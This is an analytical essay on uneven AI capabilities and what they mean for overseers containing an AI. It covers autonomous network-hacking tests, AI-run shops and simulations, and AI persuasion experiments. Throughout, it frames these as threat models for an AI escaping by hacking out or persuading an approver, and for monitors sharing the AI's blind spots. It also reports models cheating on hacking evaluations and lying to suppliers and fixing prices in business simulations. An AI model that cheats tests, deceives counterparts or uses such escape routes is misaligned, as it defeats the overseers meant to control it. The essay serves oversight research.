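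Kelly and colleagues picked questions that a model had already got wrong, so their results can't show how common such weaknesses are. The results are better evidence that the weaknesses are shrinking, because models released within months of the questions answered nearly all of them correctly on the first try. An overseer who relied on an AI being unable to count coffee mugs would be relying on a failure that now happens a few per cent of the time, and an AI that can try again may need to succeed only once.

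Do different companies' models have the same weaknesses? Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, profiled six AI systems using about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of abilities such as planning, social understanding and memory. These ratings let the researchers estimate the level of demand at which each system began to fail.

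The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, so their profiles had similar shapes. The differences between Claude and OpenAI models on Epoch's index look like variations on a common pattern, which makes sense if the companies use similar data and training methods.

This matters for overseers who use a second AI to watch the first. If both systems have the same strengths, the second can keep up with the first in areas where people can't, and the capability gap between them will be more even across areas than the gap between the first AI and unaided people. But both may miss the same things. The evidence that systems have similar profiles is also limited. A level of 4 for memory isn't equivalent to a level of 4 for social understanding, and the profiles have no human baseline. Hardly any questions were demanding enough to reach level 4, and none reached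 level 5, so Prunty and colleagues could have missed differences between systems at the top of the range.

### Why the unevenness might last

Toner suggests several reasons why AI might stay jagged. The one with the most evidence is that some answers are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good attempts, so it works best when a computer can quickly check which attempts are good. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. But nobody can score a business strategy until years later, and a plan for a child's summer has no obvious scoring rule. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have had the same boost. METR's results on judgement tasks fit this explanation.

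AI capabilities are also uneven because some tasks depend on context that is hard to put into text. A programmer can give an AI an entire codebase. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward computer systems and partly outdated guidance documents, know whom to ask for an exception, and stay on good terms with them. Little of that exists in a form anyone could paste into a chatbot. An AI kept in isolation would have a similar difficulty, because it would know less than its overseers about the building, staff and rules around it.

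Toner also points out that some users of AI face adversaries. A scientist using AI for research wants it to succeed, but a bank or an army has to expect people to try to trick its AI. Models are still vulnerable to hidden instructions in the material they read, so they are less useful in these settings than their benchmark scores suggest. Toner is concerned with where organisations can safely use AI, but the point also applies to restraining AI. An AI trying to escape would face overseers working against it, and most benchmarks don't test models against an opponent.

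Toner's last cause is the difference between mental and physical work. Many forecasts cover only tasks that a person could do remotely, which leaves out a great deal. Toner doubts that even these tasks separate cleanly from physical work. A senior scientist can advise a junior colleague over a video call, but that advice draws on decades of building and repairing equipment by hand. Event planners work mostly at a desk but still benefit from walking through the venue.

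These causes are likely to last for different lengths of time, so the gaps are unlikely to all close at a similar speed. Developers can supply missing context by connecting an AI to a company's files and messages, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so, but they will still have to wait for outcomes that take years to appear.

Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing, describes memory as a persistent weakness, because language models don't permanently learn from new tasks. He thinks that if this proves hard to fix, AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever covering everything people do. He also describes bottlenecks unrelated to ability. An AI may find promising drugs ten times faster, but the trials still need patients, and regulators still require human review.

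Developers also focus on removing bottlenecks. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. For more than a year, AI models could write the content of a presentation but couldn't make good slides, because they had to build each slide in code. Then Google released a model that could draw legible text and diagrams, which largely removed the obstacle. Mollick expects many such sudden advances, each of which will leave new gaps elsewhere.

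### Could AI research fill the gaps?

The main argument that unevenness won't last is Bostrom's, that an AI good enough at AI research will use that skill to fix its weaknesses. In DeepMind's paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last but include a version of this argument among the alternatives. In that version, unevenness may be limited to one stage of AI development, and a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever skills it lacked. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out.

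The companies are trying to build such a system. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the time of the post, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

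AI may already be speeding up research a good deal. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates from METR's study of Anthropic that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because the doubling came from extra labour, Davidson takes it as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but he thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

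Faster research won't necessarily make AI abilities more even. If an automated researcher is best at improving whatever it can measure, it will further improve AI's mathematics and coding, and the gap between these and other abilities could widen before it narrows. To improve an AI's judgement, it would need a way to tell good judgement from bad, a difficulty that also held back human researchers. METR found current models weak at designing useful tests, among other tasks. Hong similarly found that models given research tasks at Epoch AI tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

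The argument could still hold, because later models could fill the gaps, and a small gain in the ability to design tests might lead to gains in many other abilities. But automation has to reach the harder parts of research first. Gaps in vision or computer use will probably close well before gaps in slow or disputed judgements, since a program can check whether a model clicked the right button.

Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick discusses, thinks the gaps could persist without mattering. He assumes that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability grows quickly, so an AI may remain relatively bad at something and still become better at it than any person. An AI that is ten standard deviations above people at mathematics and four above them at running a shop is uneven, but far better than them at both. Overseers therefore need to know whether an AI's weakest relevant ability is still below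 their own, which they can't learn from how uneven it is. However, Pueyo's assumption that human ability is mostly fixed fits unaided people better than it fits overseers, whose tools improve along with AI.

### How long is the delay between crossings?

Suppose an AI's horizon in one ability is *R* times its horizon in another, and both double every *T* months. The weaker ability will reach any given horizon later than the stronger one by

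delay = *T* × log₂ *R*

The largest difference that METR found for computer use in 2025 was a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be about 24 months. At the slower long-run rate that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 196 days, it would be a little over three and a half years. If faster research cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the delay would be one year.

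When the two abilities grow at different rates, the delay also depends on how far away the required level is. Let *L* be the horizon that both must reach, *H*₁ and *T*₁ the present horizon and doubling time of the stronger ability, and *H*₂ and *T*₂ those of the weaker one. Then

delay = *T*₂ log₂(*L*/*H*₂) − *T*₁ log₂(*L*/*H*₁)

This table assumes that the gap is a hundredfold today and that the stronger ability doubles every 3.6 months. The 2-month and 20-month rates are the fastest and slowest in METR's 2025 comparison.

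| Doubling time of the weaker ability | Delay if the stronger ability is at the required level now | Delay if it needs three more doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 47 months | 57 months |
| 20 months | 133 months | 182 months |

The delay depends far more on how fast the weaker ability improves than on anything else in the table. If that ability doubles every two months, it will close the gap in about 30 months. If it improves as slowly as Tesla's self-driving did, the delay will be more than a decade. Nobody has measured a doubling time for deceiving an inspector or winning over a cautious approver, so nobody can say which row applies to those abilities.

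The required level may also differ between abilities. Suppose a skilled person would need eight hours to break through a software barrier but only half an hour to persuade an approver. The required time horizon for persuasion is then a sixteenth of the one for hacking, or four fewer doublings. If a system's persuasion horizon is a hundredth of its hacking horizon and both double every 3.6 months, persuasion would reach the same threshold 24 months after hacking, but would reach its own lower threshold after about nine and a half.

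The measurements add some uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. An error of that size in only one of two abilities would shift the delay by about four months.

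Doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds outside software, an ability with a two-minute horizon could quickly reach 30 minutes, which is nearly four doublings, and overseers would have much less than 24 months.

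The formula also assumes steady growth, and Mollick's example of the slides is a reason to doubt that. If inaccurate clicking is the main limit on computer use, a model that clicks accurately could gain several doublings in one release.

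## Does skill at hacking come with skill at long-range planning?

System A, the hypothetical AI that was excellent at finding software flaws but poor at planning, may be impossible. Breaking into a company's network takes dozens of steps in the right order, so any AI that can do it must be able to plan to some extent. That ability may not extend to other tasks, though. Running a shop also takes planning, and when Anthropic put an AI in charge of one, customers talked it into giving away some of the stock. This matters to overseers because an AI that was good only at hacking might get out of an isolated network and have no workable plan for what to do next.

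### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them without human help. In April 2026 it used a network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take people 20 hours by AISI's estimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring, which gives credit for nine milestones on the way to the final objective.

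AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. The difference between three and six could easily be luck, since each version had only ten attempts.

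A small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the chance of finishing a long chain. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model then needs to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4 per cent to finish six in ten. This calculation is too simple, since it predicts an average of about 18 steps for the first Mythos version when the actual average was 22, but it shows why being good at hacking includes getting through many steps without failing.

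The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The AI was also not clearly cheaper than a human expert. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each successful attack cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500 with the AI, including failed attempts, and $1,750 to $2,625 with a human expert. Bowley assumed that the expert would take 14 hours. At AISI's figure of 20 hours and the same hourly rates, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the AI.

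By December that comparison was out of date. AISI had spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network was meant to test whether a model could discover a route by itself. Two OpenAI models did so the first time AISI used it. The times and costs in this table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

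| | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At Bowley's rates, the median cost of $168 would pay a human expert for about an hour. Twelve successes in a row don't mean that the model would never fail, since a model that failed a fifth of the time would have about a 7 per cent chance of doing the same.

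AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The network was also easier to attack than a defended one. Its machines had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended.

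GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the mistake can't explain the difference between the models. But the mistake does make the result weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. The test was harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and a small network with no real users or cloud services offers fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools or larger budgets might have improved them.

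The test gives little evidence of how the models compare with people. Some coverage contrasted the fastest run's five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it. To compare the models with human attackers, AISI would have to give skilled people the same network, starting access and narrow goal.

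### Finding a flaw and using it

Hacking takes more than one ability. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found clear support only for the leap in developing exploits.

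Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them testing exploit development, into a version of its capability index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted newly recorded flaws at 21 large organisations instead. The number of serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May, just as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their software. But Anthropic was giving those companies up to $100 million worth of use, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more.

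The software library curl is a better test, because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model might be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Its clearer advantages were judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms overall.

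An attack needs both skills, so a gain in one can raise the danger sharply even if the other stays the same. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in a barrier and a 10 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw it finds. Its chance of getting through is 8 per cent. If its chance of exploiting the flaw rises to 50 per cent, its chance of getting through rises to 40 per cent. Overseers who tested only the AI's ability to find flaws would miss this increase.

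GPT-6 Astra's results are uneven too. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none at the "Elite" level. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges and 17 per cent of the hard ones, so the challenges Irregular rated hard were no harder for that model than the easy ones.

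On another set of tests, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent between the same two models. A pass-or-fail test on a single network can make a large but gradual improvement look like a sudden one, so the December result is not evidence that hacking ability suddenly appeared.

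### An AI in charge of a shop

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs started Project Vend in 2025 to see how an AI would manage a small business over weeks. They gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to the instructions Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the AI was to make profits by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The AI chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people at Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

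The AI, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, then offered them again within days.

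Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius and that the AI did worse than one would expect of a human manager. The judgement is plausible, but the company compared Claudius with an imagined manager, not with a person who had run the same shop for the same demanding customers.

In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and a display of each item's cost. It also opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Since the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, the improvement doesn't show how much better the newer models were at planning.

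One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. The executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it would presumably have had similar trouble as a monitor.

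By then Claudius could deal with honest customers but not with people who tried to trick it. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree to a contract that fixed a future price for onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law banned such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for less than the minimum wage. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, and then declared another employee the actual chief executive.

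Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try. They talked the AI into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin.

Some of these failures may have causes other than poor planning. Anthropic suspects that many came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A model that gives a customer a discount because of this training might plan much better toward another goal, such as avoiding being switched off.

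Andon Labs has since tested two AI agents, Luna and Mona, as managers of physical retail businesses, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales but lost money on an event it had agreed to for publicity. The sales figure without the costs doesn't show whether Mona managed the business well.

### A year of simulated business

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, which makes them easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Some suppliers try to take advantage of it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs.

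In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000, a profit of roughly $20 a day. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 for customers on the same simulated street. The August results appear to be the newest, but they don't cover the Astra models that broke into Zero Energy.

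The kind of misbehaviour also changed between 2025, when people exploited Claudius, and 2026, when the models began exploiting others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a contest with two other models, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

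A plan like this requires thinking several moves ahead about what a rival will need, which Claudius showed little sign of doing, but that doesn't make it a good plan. According to Distill Intelligence, Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench despite its scheming. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, but Opus 5 finished with more money. The rivals and suppliers in these tests are also software, so the results may not apply to people as determined as the *Journal*'s reporters.

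The scores rank models against one another. Without a competent person's score from the same simulated year, nobody can say whether $11,182 is above or below human level. A person might do better by spotting dishonest suppliers sooner, or worse by getting bored after a few hundred simulated orders. A Vending-Bench balance also can't be converted into a time horizon without a human score. For hacking, by contrast, AISI had estimated by February that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

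### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for more than 15 hours, so AI is not simply good at short tasks and bad at long ones. It is more useful to distinguish long tasks with goals that a program can check from open-ended planning, where the goal is vague, feedback is slow and other people are working against the plan. Most tests have only some of these features.

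| | Goal | Way to reach it | Feedback | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | exact | planted | after most steps | none |
| Zero Energy | exact | not planted | after most steps | automated defences |
| ARC-AGI-3 | exact but hidden | model must discover it | sparse | not tested |
| Vending-Bench 2 | exact | open | slow | simulated suppliers |
| Project Vend | loose | open | slow | people |

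A simulated attack has an exact goal, and an attempted step usually either works or doesn't. If a step fails, the model loses little by trying something else. A shopkeeper who sets a price too low may not find out for weeks, and even then can't easily tell whether the price, the product or the season was to blame. Vending-Bench is somewhere in between. Its final balance is easy to check, but the model gets that result only once, after thousands of decisions.

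Even when a test has an exact goal, reaching it can be a poor guide to ability. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If a model reaches the goal in a way that wouldn't work outside the test, its score overstates what it can do. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as check whether it succeeded.

ARC-AGI-3 helps to separate a hidden goal from a vague one. It puts a model in an unfamiliar environment, which the model must explore to work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, explains that the model must also identify the goal from sparse rewards. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own setup, which let it keep its earlier reasoning, and 62.7 per cent with the standard one. So a model can do very well without being told the goal, as long as there is one and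 the environment eventually confirms it. The gap between the scores also suggests that part of what looks like poor planning is poor memory, which developers can improve without retraining the model.

Zero Energy supports the same conclusion. To get through a network without a planted route, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. Such work is hard to describe without calling it planning. OpenAI's definition of its highest level of hacking risk includes planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from only a high-level goal. An AI that hacks at this level must therefore be competent at some kind of planning.

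Hacking and running a business probably both require keeping track of a long task, recovering from mistakes and noticing when an approach has failed. A model that improves at these skills should improve at both. But a shopkeeper also has to choose which goals to pursue, such as whether to lose money on a sale to keep a customer, and judge whether people are telling the truth. A hacking test on a simulated network with a fixed target and no people doesn't measure either of these abilities.

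Measuring how independent hacking and long-range planning are would require scores for the same models on several tests of each. Very few models have results for both. Claude Opus 4.6 got about halfway through The Last Ones and made a healthy profit on Vending-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and did worse than Claude Opus 5 at running a vending machine. Both cases are consistent with the two abilities rising together, though not necessarily because one depends on the other.

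The evidence suggests that AI models are better at long tasks with checkable results than at open-ended planning. Claudius failed at things that most managers would find easy, and newer models also fell short on the judgement tasks at METR and Epoch AI. The size of the gap is much less certain. Claudius ran on models from 2025, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra exaggerates the gap by including a year of progress in the models. Part of the gap may also close without better models. Anthropic made Claudius more profitable by requiring it to follow a checking procedure, which turned some vague decisions into small tasks with clear answers.

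An attack on a defended network would require both hacking and long-range planning. Defenders change their methods and may watch an intruder for some time before acting, so a step that appears to work may actually give the attacker away. In April AISI said it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If GPT-6.2 Astra could still find ways through such a network but kept getting caught because it didn't anticipate the defenders, that would be better evidence than anything in Claudius's accounts that a model can be good at hacking without being good at long-range planning.

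## Does persuasiveness grow with general ability?

An AI that couldn't hack its way out of an isolated network might still talk someone into letting it out. Sam Altman predicted, in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. AI is now more persuasive than professional persuaders in one setting, text conversations with strangers. More capable models tend to be more persuasive, but a model's training and instructions can matter more than its size, so the most capable model isn't always the most persuasive.

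### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement about public policy from 0 to 100. They then read a message or chat with an AI that has instructions to change their mind, and rate the statement again. A control group reads nothing or chats about something unrelated. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the persuasive effect is

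effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group

Suppose the persuaded group and the control group both start at 40, and the persuaded group ends at 53 while the control group ends at 41. The effect is 12 points, because one point of the change would have happened anyway. The effect is an average, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in ten moved by 100. To compare AI with people, researchers add a group that talks to a human persuader.

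Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled these comparisons and attributed much of the conflict to differences in context.

### AI against trained persuaders

Much of the best evidence comes from a group around Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and AISI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), their most demanding test, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions for about 14 minutes without knowing whether their partner was human.

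The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 87 tournament winners came from a three-week contest with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers were professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
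|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any stage. They improved by about one point, which could be luck. Even the best individual persuader was about four points below the AI.

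The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. But overseers control both, and an AI that could send them only short, slow messages might be no more persuasive than a very good debater.

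In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The changes of opinion had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again in September 2026, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading matters a good deal for elections but not much for human approval, because an approver only has to stay persuaded until they approve.

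System A, which had no advantage over its overseers in persuasion, therefore poorly represents a leading model in 2026, at least when it comes to persuading strangers who have little at stake.

### Size, training and instructions

General ability seems to increase persuasiveness most among the least capable models. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 American adults in the spring of 2024. Participants read a single message of about 200 words on a policy issue, written by one of 24 language models or a human researcher, while a control group saw no message. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and none of the models did significantly better than the human writers.

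Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with three trillion parameters (adjustable values) would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. The smallest models did badly partly because they often failed to write a coherent message that stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The leading models already did this every time, so they could not become more persuasive by getting better at it.

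An AI can be more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction, but it was a smaller study.

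The *Science* experiments compared several ways to make an AI more persuasive. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
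| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The second row compares versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which were about the same size. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from scale. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both of which Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be considerably larger.

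To choose between replies, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past conversations how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the first model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, which had needed about fifty times as much computing power to train. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the result shows that a weak model can be very persuasive with a stronger one choosing its replies, but not that it could be as persuasive without that help.

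The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that checkers rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would have an effect of 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. The errors don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. People are poor at noticing false claims, though an overseer with a fact-checking tool would do better. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

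Personal data has mattered less than many people feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of moving the participant towards its side were 81 per cent higher than those of a human opponent without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, it was not clearly more or less persuasive than people. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it, but an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026. Correcting a calculation error showed that the difference could plausibly be due to chance. An AI might also learn much more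 about an overseer over months of working together than these six demographic facts.

### Can the weaker model be the more persuasive one?

The ranking of leading models by persuasiveness can depend on a single line of instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On immigration, the models raised support for a policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the second of their two experiments, in November 2025, they told each model either simply to persuade or to persuade with facts. The table shows the increase in the percentage of people who took the AI's side.

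| | Simply persuade | Persuade with facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first under one instruction and last under the other. The figures are uncertain by several points, so the order in the middle means little, but in the first experiment GPT-4.1 had a drop similar to GPT-5's. Averaged over both instructions, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, even though Grok 4's developer had reported that it scored about twice as high on a very hard academic exam as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier.

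*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong positive correlation between general capability and persuasiveness in conversations on nine controversial topics. The less persuasive models sometimes hardened the views they were trying to change. Both results can be true if strong models are more persuasive than weak ones, but general ability predicts little about which strong models are the most persuasive. The *Science* experiments fit this explanation. Persuasiveness rose reliably with model size when the researchers gave every model the same post-training, but not among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

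A general capability score therefore indicates fairly well whether a model can persuade at all, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models persuades better. The score would be an even poorer guide if a developer trained a model to persuade, as the researchers did with the reward model.

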